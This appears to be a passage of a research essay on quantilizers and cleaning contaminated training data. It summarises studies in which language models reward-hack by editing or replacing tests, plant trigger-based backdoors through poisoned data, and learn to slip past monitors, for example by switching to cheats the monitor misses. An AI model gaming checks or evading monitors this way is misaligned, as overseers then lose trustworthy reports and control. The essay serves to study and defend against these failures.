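| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
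| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

More contamination made cheating start earlier in all three models and raised the final cheating rate in the two Qwen models. The researchers conclude that the share of cheats matters. But every set had 2,000 answers, so the number of cheats rose along with the share, from 100 to 200 and 400, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

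Their main experiment gives better evidence, and it suggests that the share of cheats in the training data matters more than the number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the full set, which had roughly 190 cheats among 15,599 answers. It cheated about 80% of the time after training on the smaller set, which had only 100 cheats but also fewer honest answers. However, the larger set also gave the model much more practice at solving the problems honestly.

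Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the opposite for a different kind of bad data. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. A few of the documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

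The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They increased the number of ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of bad examples. Unlike the three sets in *Countdown-Code*, this design separates the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share of the training data.

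*Countdown-Code* suggests that its models needed a higher share of bad examples because they were smaller. Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, since the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained had a fifth as many parameters as the 3B models in the table. The trigger may matter more. Documents without the trigger have little effect on what the model does when the trigger appears, so adding more of them barely weakens the attack. In *Countdown-Code*, the honest and cheating examples are answers to the same kind of problem, so each honest answer trains the model not to cheat. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

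For a quantilizer that picks directly from recordings, the share of malicious recordings matters by definition. Suppose 250 malicious recordings all have top scores and q is 1%. They make up 25% of the quantilizer's picks if there are 100,000 recordings in total, but 0.25% if there are 10 million. Collecting more honest recordings therefore helps, provided the number of malicious ones doesn't also grow.

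This dilution can fail if a model trained on the recordings supplies the actions. Souly and colleagues did not test selection by score, but some of their attacks worked nearly every time the trigger appeared. With the trigger present, almost every action the model proposes could be malicious, even though malicious examples are a negligible share of its training data and its outputs look normal without the trigger. Random checks would miss the problem unless some included the trigger. A quantilizer would discard gibberish if the model still proposed some sensible answers and those answers scored higher, but it would keep a harmful answer that scored well.

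## Is it better to clean the data before selecting or after?

With an imperfect detector, cleaning before selection leaves fewer malicious actions among the agent's picks than cleaning afterwards. The difference disappears if the designers replace each action removed after selection with the next one down the ranking, which also takes far less work than checking all the data. But in either order, the detector has to catch malicious actions that the proxy wrongly ranks highly.

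### Four points at which to clean

Designers can clean:

- the demonstrations, before they train a model on them;
- the actions that the model proposes, before ranking;
- the top fraction, after ranking;
- the single action that the agent picks, before it is carried out.

Cleaning the demonstrations and cleaning the proposals are the same step when an agent picks directly from recordings, as at the support desk. They differ when the agent samples from a generative model, the construction that *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers. Such a model can propose malicious actions that no demonstrator took, so clean demonstrations don't guarantee clean proposals. However, designers have to clean every new batch of proposals, while they clean a set of demonstrations only once.

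*Countdown-Code* describes a similar trade-off. Removing cheats before training required an exact check of every answer, but only once. Penalizing cheats during reinforcement learning required checking throughout, but the check could be simple, because comparing the files before and after shows whether the model tampered with them.

A detector here is any person, program or model that decides whether to remove an action. Its recall, r, is the share of malicious actions it catches, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of honest actions it flags.

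### The same detector gives two results

Suppose 500 of the 100,000 support replies are false assurances (ε = 0.5%) and all of them outrank every honest reply. The agent uses q = 1%. The detector catches 90% of false assurances and flags no honest replies, so it misses 50 false assurances whether it runs before or after selection.

If the company cleans first, it removes 450 replies and 99,550 remain. The top 1% of those is about 995 replies, which include the 50 missed false assurances. The agent therefore gives a false assurance 5.0% of the time.

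If the company selects first, the top 1,000 contains 500 false assurances and 500 honest replies. The detector removes 450 of the false assurances, leaving 50 among the remaining 550 replies, so the agent now gives a false assurance 9.1% of the time.

In general, the malicious share of picks is

- about ε(1 − r)/q after cleaning first;
- ε(1 − r)/(q − εr) after cleaning the top fraction, as long as ε is no larger than q.

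The numerators are the same because the detector misses the same actions. The denominators differ because cleaning afterwards takes the removed actions out of the small selected pool. Cleaning first takes them out of the whole dataset, where their absence hardly matters. With a recall of 90% and q = 1%, the results are:

| Contamination rate ε | No cleaning | Cleaning first | Cleaning the top fraction |
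|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 2% | 100% | about 20% | 100% |

In the last row, false assurances fill the entire top 1,000. The detector removes 900 of them, so the agent can pick only from the 100 it missed. A perfect detector would leave the agent with nothing to pick. If the data is cleaned first, the agent is limited to false assurances only when the ones the detector missed can fill the selected fraction by themselves. With 90% recall, that requires a contamination rate of about 10% instead of 1%.

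### Cleaning afterwards shrinks the selected fraction

The 550 replies that survive cleaning are 0.55% of the original 100,000. The agent picks each of them with probability 1/550, which is about 182 times its base probability. The company still thinks of its agent as a 1% quantilizer with a cap of 100, but the guarantee has weakened to 182. If the detector removes a share g of the selected pool, the cap rises from 1/q to

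1/(q(1 − g))

The higher cap matters most for harms that the detector isn't designed to catch. Suppose one of the 500 honest replies at the top also reveals another customer's address. A detector of false assurances wouldn't flag it. The agent would send that reply once in 1,000 decisions before cleaning and once in 550 after.

Cleaning the top fraction therefore gives the same result as cleaning first and then choosing a stricter q of 0.55%. That isn't always bad, since the honest replies in the smaller pool are the 500 best-rated, while cleaning first adds about 450 lower-rated ones. But a designer who wants a stricter q can set it directly. Cleaning after selection makes the effective q depend on how many replies the detector removes, so it shrinks most when the data are most contaminated.

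A smaller pool also hurts an agent that learns from the selected actions. The pinball quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have had 38 games to imitate. Removing 45% of them would leave 21.

### Refilling from the ranking

The company can avoid the shrinkage by checking replies from the best-rated down until it has 1,000 that the detector hasn't flagged. At ε = 0.5%, it first checks the 500 false assurances, and the detector misses 50 of them. It then needs 950 honest replies, so it stops after 1,450 checks. The malicious share is 50 in 1,000, or 5.0%, and the cap is back at 100.

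This gives the same 1,000 replies as cleaning all 100,000 and then taking the best 1,000. Both procedures end with the 1,000 highest-ranked replies that the detector does not flag, and checking lower-ranked replies can't change that list. This assumes that whether the detector flags a reply doesn't depend on the other replies, and that the ranking doesn't change.

Refill also works at ε = 2%. The checkers review 2,000 false assurances, keep 200 by mistake, and add 800 honest replies. This takes 2,800 checks and leaves a malicious share of 20%. In general, if there are no false alarms, the number of checks is the size of the dataset multiplied by q + εr.

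At two minutes per check, the three approaches compare as follows for ε = 0.5%:

| What the company checks | Replies checked | Hours of work | Malicious share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 100,000 | 3,333 | 5.0% |
| The top 1,000, without refill | 1,000 | 33 | 9.1% |
| From the top down, with refill | 1,450 | 48 | 5.0% |

Fifteen extra hours of checking nearly halve the malicious share. Another 3,285 hours would not reduce it further for this agent, but they may still be worthwhile if the company plans to train a model on the whole dataset or to change the proxy, since a new proxy would bring unchecked replies to the top of the ranking.

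The same shortcut works for best-of-100. The agent can check the top proposal and move to the next one if the detector flags it. With the same contamination rate and detector, it picks a malicious proposal 4.9% of the time, compared with 39% without a detector. Checking all 100 proposals first gives the same 4.9%, but checking from the top averages fewer than 1.5 checks per decision. Throwing away the whole batch after a flag and drawing 100 new proposals is slightly worse, at 6.1%.

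### Flags near the top are more often right

Selecting first makes malicious actions easier to find when they score well, because they make up a larger share of the selected data. A random sample of 100 from all the replies has only a 39% chance of including any of the 500 false assurances, while a random sample of 100 from the top 1,000 would almost certainly contain dozens.

Running a detector on only the top 1,000 replies also produces fewer false alarms. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking on about 5,000 transcripts, and the share of honest transcripts they wrongly flagged ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, a detector run on all 100,000 support replies would flag about 2,190 honest replies along with 450 false assurances, so only 17% of its flags would be right. On the top 1,000, it would flag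 the same 450 false assurances but only 11 honest replies, so 98% of its flags would be right. If a person reviews every flag before removing anything, checking only the top 1,000 also saves most of that work.

### Checking only the chosen action

The company could leave the pool alone and check each reply just before the agent sends it. The result depends on what happens after the check flags a reply.

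If the agent redraws from the same 1,000 replies until one passes the detector, the outcome is the same as cleaning the top fraction without refill, so 9.1% of the replies it sends are false assurances. At ε = 2%, every reply in the pool is a false assurance, so the agent redraws until it finds one that the detector misses.

If the agent instead hands the conversation to a clerk after the first flag, it sends a false assurance in 5.0% of all conversations and a clerk takes over in 45%. No reply becomes more than 100 times likelier than it was in the data, because the agent doesn't sample another reply after a flag. At ε = 2%, the agent sends a false assurance in 10% of conversations and clerks handle the remaining 90%. That would make the agent nearly useless, but the company would at least notice the problem from the number of handovers. The clerks will still give some false assurances.

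### When fewer malicious actions reach the top

The calculations so far assume that every malicious action outranks every honest one. If only a share t of the malicious actions reach the selected fraction, cleaning after selection leaves a malicious share of ε·t(1 − r)/(q − ε·t·r). Cleaning first leaves roughly ε·t(1 − r)/q, or slightly more, because removing high-scoring actions lowers the cut-off and lets in a few more malicious actions.

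Suppose 200 of the 500 false assurances are in the top 1,000 and the rest have very low ratings. Cleaning after selection leaves 20 among 820 replies, or 2.4%, compared with 2.0% for cleaning first. The order matters less here because the detector removes only 18% of the selected replies. A designer can use the share of selected replies that the detector flags to judge how much refill would help, without knowing how many actions are malicious. Refill makes almost no difference if the detector flags 1% of them, but it halves the malicious share if the detector flags half.

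### False alarms can remove the best honest actions

If removed actions are not replaced, false alarms raise the malicious share of the pool by removing honest actions. Cleaning multiplies the odds of a malicious pick by (1 − r)/(1 − f), where r is the fraction of malicious actions the detector flags and f is the fraction of honest actions it flags. A detector that flags both equally often therefore shrinks the pool without lowering the malicious share.

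The best honest actions may be especially likely to look suspicious. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help label coding attempts as honest or cheating, and a human annotator then reviewed 305 of the labels. Two of the nine disagreements involved programs that printed the same output for every input. Cheating programs often do this, but in these cases it was the correct solution.

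Suppose the support-desk detector wrongly flags 60% of the 500 best honest replies and no others. Without refill, 200 honest replies and 50 false assurances remain, so the malicious share is 20% instead of 9.1%. With refill, the share is still 5.0%, but the company must make 1,750 checks, and 750 of the honest replies it keeps come from below the best 500.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, measured the trade-off between recall and false alarms in a small simulated task where an agent had to match orders with delivery records. The agent could raise its visible score without doing the work by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence. Of 60 runs by a small language model, 14 included such an attempt, 44 were honest (mostly failures), and two fit neither group.

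A small detector model caught 4 of the 14 exploits under one prompt and flagged none of the 44 honest runs. Under a stricter prompt, it caught 13 exploits but flagged 24 honest runs. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 exploits and flagged one honest run. The table applies these rates to the support desk's top 1,000, half of which are false assurances.

| Detector | Malicious share without refill | Malicious share with refill | Checks with refill |
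|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, first prompt | 42% | 36% | 1,143 |
| Small model, stricter prompt | 14% | 3.6% | 2,621 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27% | 18% | 1,341 |

With only 14 exploits, the underlying rates are very uncertain, and they may not carry over to customer support. But the comparison illustrates how refill changes which detector is best. The stricter prompt looks poor for judging individual runs, because it flags more than half of the honest ones. But it may be the best of the three for cleaning a large dataset, since the company can replace the honest replies it loses.

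But those replacements have to be good. With the stricter prompt, the checkers go through about 2,120 honest replies to keep 964. If the data contain 2,000 excellent honest replies and the rest are ordinary, this uses up all 2,000. On a hard task with only a few hundred honest successes, refill would soon run out of them and start adding failures.

### Recall may be lowest where it matters most

A detector's overall recall can be misleading because selection keeps only the malicious actions that score well. Jiang and colleagues collected data from a coding model that could edit the tests that graded it on some problems. The evaluation set for those problems contained 2,478 cheating attempts, but only 333 passed the visible tests while failing hidden ones. Most of the others failed outright, and selection by test results would have discarded them anyway.

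Suppose a detector catches 95% of the failed cheats and half of the successful ones, or 89% of these attempts overall. A company that applied the 89% figure to the support desk would expect a malicious share of 5.5% after cleaning with refill. But if the detector caught only half of the false assurances at the top, the actual share would be 25%.

*HACKTRACE* provides some evidence of such a gap. One of its detectors reads the coding model's internal activity while the model writes. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest attempts, the detector caught 92% of cheats overall but 71% on problems where the model could edit the tests. On those problems, it gave a cheat a higher suspicion score than an honest attempt at the same problem 98% of the time. Among attempts that passed the visible tests, this fell to 91%. Several other detectors had a similar drop.

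The drop is uncertain because only 17 problems had both cheating and honest passes. It also didn't appear on problems with read-only tests, where the same detector scored above 99% on both measures. A version that also examined the finished files caught 98% of cheats on problems with editable tests, at the same false-alarm rate. So low recall among high-scoring cheats is a risk to test for, though some detectors largely avoid it.

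Recall can also vary with the kind of data. Quan and colleagues compared detectors across all their data, and the four strongest had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long tool-use transcripts than on the rest. Those collections differed from the others in many ways, so length may not be the cause.

Unfamiliar exploits are another weak point. Kezendirane also tested a trick that none of the prompts mentioned, in which the agent added easy orders from outside the task to raise its completion rate. Gemini usually described the trick correctly but flagged it in none of 25 new runs, even under a prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. A simple program that caught all 14 known exploits missed this one every time. The small model flagged all 25 runs, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened.

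The misses are therefore often concentrated in certain kinds of malicious action. A detector with 90% recall might catch every familiar exploit and miss every example of a new one. Running it a second time would find nothing more, and the agent would select the new exploit as strongly as before. Cleaning first doesn't help, because an action that the detector misses and the proxy scores highly gets through in either order.

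### When the detector and the proxy make the same mistakes

In the extreme case, a company uses the proxy itself as the detector. Suppose it deletes the worst-rated half of its replies to improve quality. All 500 false assurances survive, so the contamination rate doubles to 1%. If the agent then picks from the best 1,000 replies, its pool is the same as before. If it picks from the top 1% of the 50,000 remaining replies, its pool is the best 500, all of which are false assurances.

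The first filter in *Countdown-Code* was of this kind, which is why cheats remained among the answers it kept.

A detector can also share the proxy's errors because it relies on the same signs of success. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, studied how language models judged transcripts of coding agents. When the user in a transcript accepted a solution without noticing the cheat, the detector often cited that acceptance as a reason to call the work honest. At the support desk, this detector would clear a false assurance because it pleased the customer, who rated it highly for the same reason.

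*OSReward* (2026) found a similar bias in models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. These models accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones. They relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures that ended with a claim of success.

If the demonstrations come from a language model, a detector built on another model may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A stronger detector may therefore catch more cheats overall but still miss the ones a strong model produces.

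#### Adding more detectors

Suppose the company uses three detectors, each with 90% recall, and removes a reply if any of them flags it. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same false assurance only once in 1,000, and probably none of the 500 would survive. But if 5% of false assurances get past every detector, about 25 survive however many detectors the company adds. With refill, those 25 make up 2.5% of the agent's picks. Each extra detector also adds false alarms.

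Real detectors seem to be far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models from several companies on a standard benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies, and six judges carried about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8, because models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within them. That suggests choosing a varied panel over one made up of the most accurate models, although these judges weren't looking for cheating specifically.

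Disagreement among detectors can identify doubtful actions for a person to review. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that it can't reveal an error that every detector misses. A false assurance that pleases the customer and gets past every detector looks exactly like an excellent honest reply.

Evidence that the proxy doesn't use helps more. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied judges that score an answer without a correct one to compare it with. Larger or more varied judges still shared a blind spot for convincing wrong answers. The paper recommends making the judge commit to its own answer before it considers the one it has to score. A judge that can't solve the problem may be able to run a check with a tool. Similarly, a checker at the support desk can look up in the repair log whether the fault was fixed, which can expose even a convincing false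 assurance. The chat alone gives the checker little more evidence than the customer had.

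## How well has cleaning worked on real training data?

A model trained on cleaned recordings can still produce the kind of action the designers deleted, because it may learn the tendency from the remaining examples or have had it before training. Deleting the cheats from the *Countdown-Code* demonstrations kept one model from cheating, but other experiments had worse results, even when the researchers removed every cheat they could find.

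### Honest answers that taught models to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. They then took three steps:

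1. They generated answers under an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. The model cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones and removed any cheats that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on those examples with the instruction deleted.

The trained model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Cheating fell when the researchers instead left the instruction in place during training.

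The likely cause is the reasoning before each program. The filter judged only the final program, but the model trained on the reasoning too. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that a test case was wrong. With the instruction deleted, these passages became examples of a model thinking about beating the tests without being asked to.

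The same 146 examples also raised cheating in GPT-4o. They lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. Even those two models ended up cheating more than they did after training with the instruction in place.

A company could easily make this mistake in customer support. It might ask a model for replies that get the best possible ratings, delete the replies that contain false assurances, and train on the rest. The remaining replies would all be true, but some might come with reasoning about what the customer is unlikely to check.

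#### Could missed cheats explain the result?

One reader of the post doubted that the data was clean, since a language model had judged it. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough to check much of it by hand. That check found two or three cheats that the judge had missed, and Azarbal removed them. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge which was the cheat.

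One or two missed cheats would still be about 1% of 146 examples, close to the 1.2% in *Countdown-Code*. But in that paper, the two models with the highest eventual cheating rates seldom cheated right after fine-tuning. They cheated often only after reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues used fine-tuning alone, so one or two missed cheats seem unlikely to explain their result.

Another reader suspected that filtering had changed the mix of problems. If the filter drops problems where the model tends to cheat, the remaining examples discuss cheating mostly where it wouldn't work. Azarbal replied that the model answered each problem ten times, which often left an honest answer even when the problem made cheating tempting. If the model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, ten samples include at least one honest answer 65% of the time.

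A third objection was that the result was hardly surprising because the reasoning was so suspicious. Azarbal drew ten examples at random and judged two to be as suspicious as the worst ones in the post, one borderline and seven innocent. Training on the programs without the reasoning would settle the matter. Azarbal agreed that this experiment would be valuable but hadn't run it.

The post also reports that these honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on nothing but cheats. The comparison is less striking because, as a commenter noted, the ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, found that the effect depends on the direction of the change in prompt. Encouraging misbehaviour during generation and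 dropping the encouragement for training strongly induces misbehaviour, while an appropriate contrast between the two prompts reduces it.

#### When the teacher is the problem

A filter that checks only the content of the data can also miss what a student model learns from its teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a student write its own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each piece of text. The student started as a copy of the model that the researchers had misaligned to make the teacher. It became misaligned even though it never trained on text the teacher wrote. They conclude that the safety of this kind of training depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the data. They also cite earlier work on production training, where filtering out episodes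 of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed.

### Discarding flagged answers or penalizing them

In reinforcement learning, designers can either remove an answer that a detector flags or punish it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two options on Qwen3-4B. Most of the details come from the project's longer write-up, *Steering RL Training*.

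The model had to solve programming problems, and a function named in the prompt checked its programs. The model could replace the check by defining a function with the same name, though the prompt didn't mention this. Before training, it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it cheated in 79% of answers and replaced the check in another 14% that were correct anyway. Replacing the check became about a thousand times as common, although nobody had given the model examples of it.

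The researchers then added a monitor that flagged cheats. In some runs they excluded flagged answers from training. In others they gave flagged answers a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer.

With a monitor that was always right, penalizing flagged answers kept cheating near zero, while discarding them let it reach 0.9%. That rate is small but about ten times the original, even though no successful cheat contributed to training. The monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests. Correct answers that also replaced the check earned full reward, so replacing the check became more common, and some cheating came with it. As in the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, the filter removed bad outcomes but left in the behaviour that leads to them.

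Both methods otherwise worked well. With the perfect monitor, the models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

#### What happens when the monitor makes mistakes

The researchers next tried worse monitors, with three training runs for each setting. They made the perfect monitor less accurate by flipping some of its labels, and they also tested two realistic monitors, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

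- With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty, cheating averaged 15%, because one run took up cheating and the others did not.
- With the probe and a penalty, cheating stayed at 0%, though the probe was only about 80% accurate. When the researchers discarded flagged answers instead, one run took up cheating.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the cheats. Penalizing still gave some protection, while two of the three runs with discarding took up cheating.

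Across all the monitors, the final cheating rate was above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with a penalty. But at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties, probably because penalizing an honest answer also discourages whatever was good about it.

A monitor's accuracy didn't clearly predict how much the model would cheat. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or 40–60%, so a single run could easily mislead, and three are too few to rank the monitors. The probe's advantage over the 90% accurate monitor may be chance, or the probe may have detected signs that came before cheating, as the researchers suggest.

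#### How large must the penalty be?

The rewards in *Steering RL Training* show why a penalty can fail. An answer in the right format earned 0.5, and passing the check earned another 3. If the monitor catches a share r of cheats and the penalty is 3, a cheat earns 3.5 − 3r on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s, leaving false alarms aside. Cheating therefore pays better whenever

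s < 1 − r

A monitor that misses 10% of cheats leaves cheating worthwhile on every problem that the model solves honestly less than 10% of the time. In the failed run, a cheat earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest failure earned 0.5, so training kept reinforcing cheats even though the monitor caught 90% of them. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a cheat to −0.1, but it would also have penalized wrongly flagged honest answers more heavily.

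Discarding has a different weakness. As the monitor flags more answers, fewer remain to learn from, and correct answers are rare among them, so a few missed cheats can make up most of the rewarded examples. In one run with the probe, cheating took over while the monitor was discarding more than half of the answers.

Models may also learn to get past the monitor. In runs where the model started cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of these runs, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged more than half of the longest ones. The researchers consider this only suggestive because it rests on very few runs.

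### Labelling one cheat in five

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use an imperfect detector differently. Their method, GRAFT, trains the model on the flagged examples but confines what it learns from them to a part of the model that the developers later delete.

GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. An unflagged example updates both sets. A flagged example updates only the "forget" set, with an update twice as large to keep the overall strength of training the same. The developers switch off the forget set for a small share of training, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it, and delete it after training.

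In their largest test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models doing coding tasks. Half the recordings were cheats, and the researchers labelled a random 20% of those. Removing only the labelled cheats would have left a dataset that was still 44% cheats. They compared GRAFT with other methods, including perfect filtering, which removed every cheat.

On 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model and the perfectly filtered model each cheated less than about 5% of the time in ordinary use. When a prompt told them to cheat, the perfectly filtered model cheated on roughly 30% of tasks and the GRAFT model on none. The untrained model also cheated on about 30%, which suggests that perfect filtering kept training from increasing the model's tendency to cheat but didn't reduce it.

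Each method had only one training run, and zero cheats in 99 tasks is still consistent with a rate of 3%. Ward and colleagues also point out that refusing to cheat when told to isn't always desirable, because the model is then ignoring its user. Their labels were a random sample of the cheats, whereas a real detector tends to miss particular kinds.

#### A monitor with a blind spot

A second experiment, by Ward and colleagues, used a monitor with a blind spot. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the contaminated *Countdown-Code* demonstrations, it cheated 4.7% of the time. They then applied reinforcement learning. The monitor caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheat.

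With a penalty on flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test. Instead, it learned to delete the rule that each number may be used only once, and the share of answers that did this rose from 1.6% to about 26%. The monitor no longer flagged anything, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the model was honest.

The GRAFT model cheated on up to 38% of answers during training, but only 1.6% after the researchers deleted the forget set. In a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the start. One possible reason for the low cheating rate is that GRAFT doesn't penalize detected cheats, so a model that already earns its reward through them has little to gain from discovering undetected ones.

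In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, both filtering and penalties left high rates of undetected cheating. GRAFT lowered cheating further, often even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheats it could recognize, but it often made the model somewhat worse at the real task.

GRAFT depends on the detected cheats resembling the missed ones. In one toy task, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" or "actually" to its answers to sums. When the researchers changed the monitor so that it missed "indeed", the word the model used most at the start, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The researchers chose settings in which penalties fail, so the study doesn't show how often a real monitor would cause this problem.

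### How much missed contamination can a model tolerate?

Studies that vary the share of bad data have found harm at very different levels. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and found sharp losses of accuracy and safety when 10% were incorrect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained on sets of 6,000 examples and looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data in a narrow area makes a model misbehave much more widely. The minimum share of bad data needed to produce it was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

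Neither figure is a safe limit for a quantilizer, because both describe when misbehaviour becomes visible in ordinary samples. A 1% quantilizer can raise an easily overlooked misbehaviour rate of 0.5% to 50%. *Persona Features* found that an internal pattern linked to misalignment was active when 5% of the training data was bad, while tests of the model's behaviour still showed no misalignment.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested much lower rates by training the same image generator from scratch on about 8 million images. They varied the share of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones, and then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe pictures.

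| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

In the second row, the contamination added only about four percentage points to the rate of unsafe images. Most of the unsafe images would have appeared anyway, though Friedrich and colleagues describe the result as a 17-fold amplification.

Missed images don't seem to explain the 16.6%. When the researchers removed every image that any of four detectors flagged, 14.7% of the total, the rate fell only to 13.6%, though they estimated that about 1% of the remaining images were unsafe. They suspect that the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, which no filter on individual images could prevent.

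In this experiment, the same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. The share of bad examples therefore mattered for this model, unlike in the trigger attacks that Souly and colleagues studied.

#### Data with no obvious bad examples

In ordinary training data, the harmful examples may not look harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used 1,000 conversations from the public dataset UltraChat, all of which had passed content moderation. In one comparison, training on them raised a misalignment score by 0.13. Filtering them first with a language model lowered the increase only to 0.12, and discarding half of them at random raised it to 0.21. A filter that also used forecasts of how the data would change the model added the least misalignment on three of the four models tested and tied for the least with the plain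 filter on the fourth.

Removal works when developers know which examples cause a problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied models that had learned to reject true statements because their training data included many examples of rejecting false ones. Removing those examples reduced the problem, as did adding examples of accepting true statements. The models still rejected more than 90% of false statements. The researchers had identified the cause before they cleaned the data, and the examples they removed led directly to the unwanted behaviour.

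### Counting malicious actions in the model's own samples

When a trained model supplies the actions, the contamination rate in the cost bound is the rate at which the model produces malicious actions, which can be well above the rate in the cleaned data. The perfect filter in *Steering RL Training* kept every successful cheat out of training, yet the model still cheated 0.9% of the time. At that rate, a 1% quantilizer could pick a malicious action up to 90% of the time.

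The actual share of cheats among passing answers depends on how often honest attempts pass. It is about 4% if one in five honest attempts passes, and 48% if one in a hundred passes, assuming the model cheats no more often on harder problems.

Designers therefore have to measure the rate on the model's own samples, under the conditions the agent will work in. When Friedrich and colleagues gave their image generators safe prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe however contaminated the training data was, so a test with only safe prompts would have missed the effect of contamination. Measurements can also go out of date with further training, which raised the unsafe rate of their cleanest model by 8.7 percentage points even though the new training pictures were all safe.

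The check also has to be independent of the detector used for cleaning. In the *Countdown-Code* test by Ward and colleagues, the original monitor would have measured a rate of zero when the true rate was over a quarter.

Checking the highest-scoring samples takes far less work than checking random ones. Suppose the support company generates 100 replies to each of 300 customer questions, ranks each set by predicted rating and checks only the top reply in each. If it finds no false assurances, the 95% upper limit on the malicious share of a best-of-100 agent's picks is about 1%. Reaching the same limit through the cost bound would take about 30,000 clean checks of unranked replies, enough to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is malicious. The result holds only for the score and the kinds of question tested, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either one or retrained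 the model.

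## What else can limit the multiplication?

Cleaning works only if somebody can recognize a malicious action. The remedies in this section instead change how the agent selects or learns, so nobody has to judge individual actions. They all reduce performance somewhat, and each works only against certain kinds of misconduct.

### Selecting a larger fraction

A larger q lowers both the cap on multiplication, 1/q, and the expected score. This can be a good trade. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and the top 10% averages 1.75. Moving from q = 1% to q = 10% therefore loses about a third of the improvement over the mean but cuts the cap from 100 to 10. The actual factor falls less when malicious and honest scores overlap. If malicious actions score one standard deviation higher on average, for example, it falls from about 9 to 3.9.

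On pass/fail tasks, raising q has no effect while q stays below the pass rate. Raising it above that rate only adds failures, so a user who keeps asking until something passes cancels the benefit of raising q.

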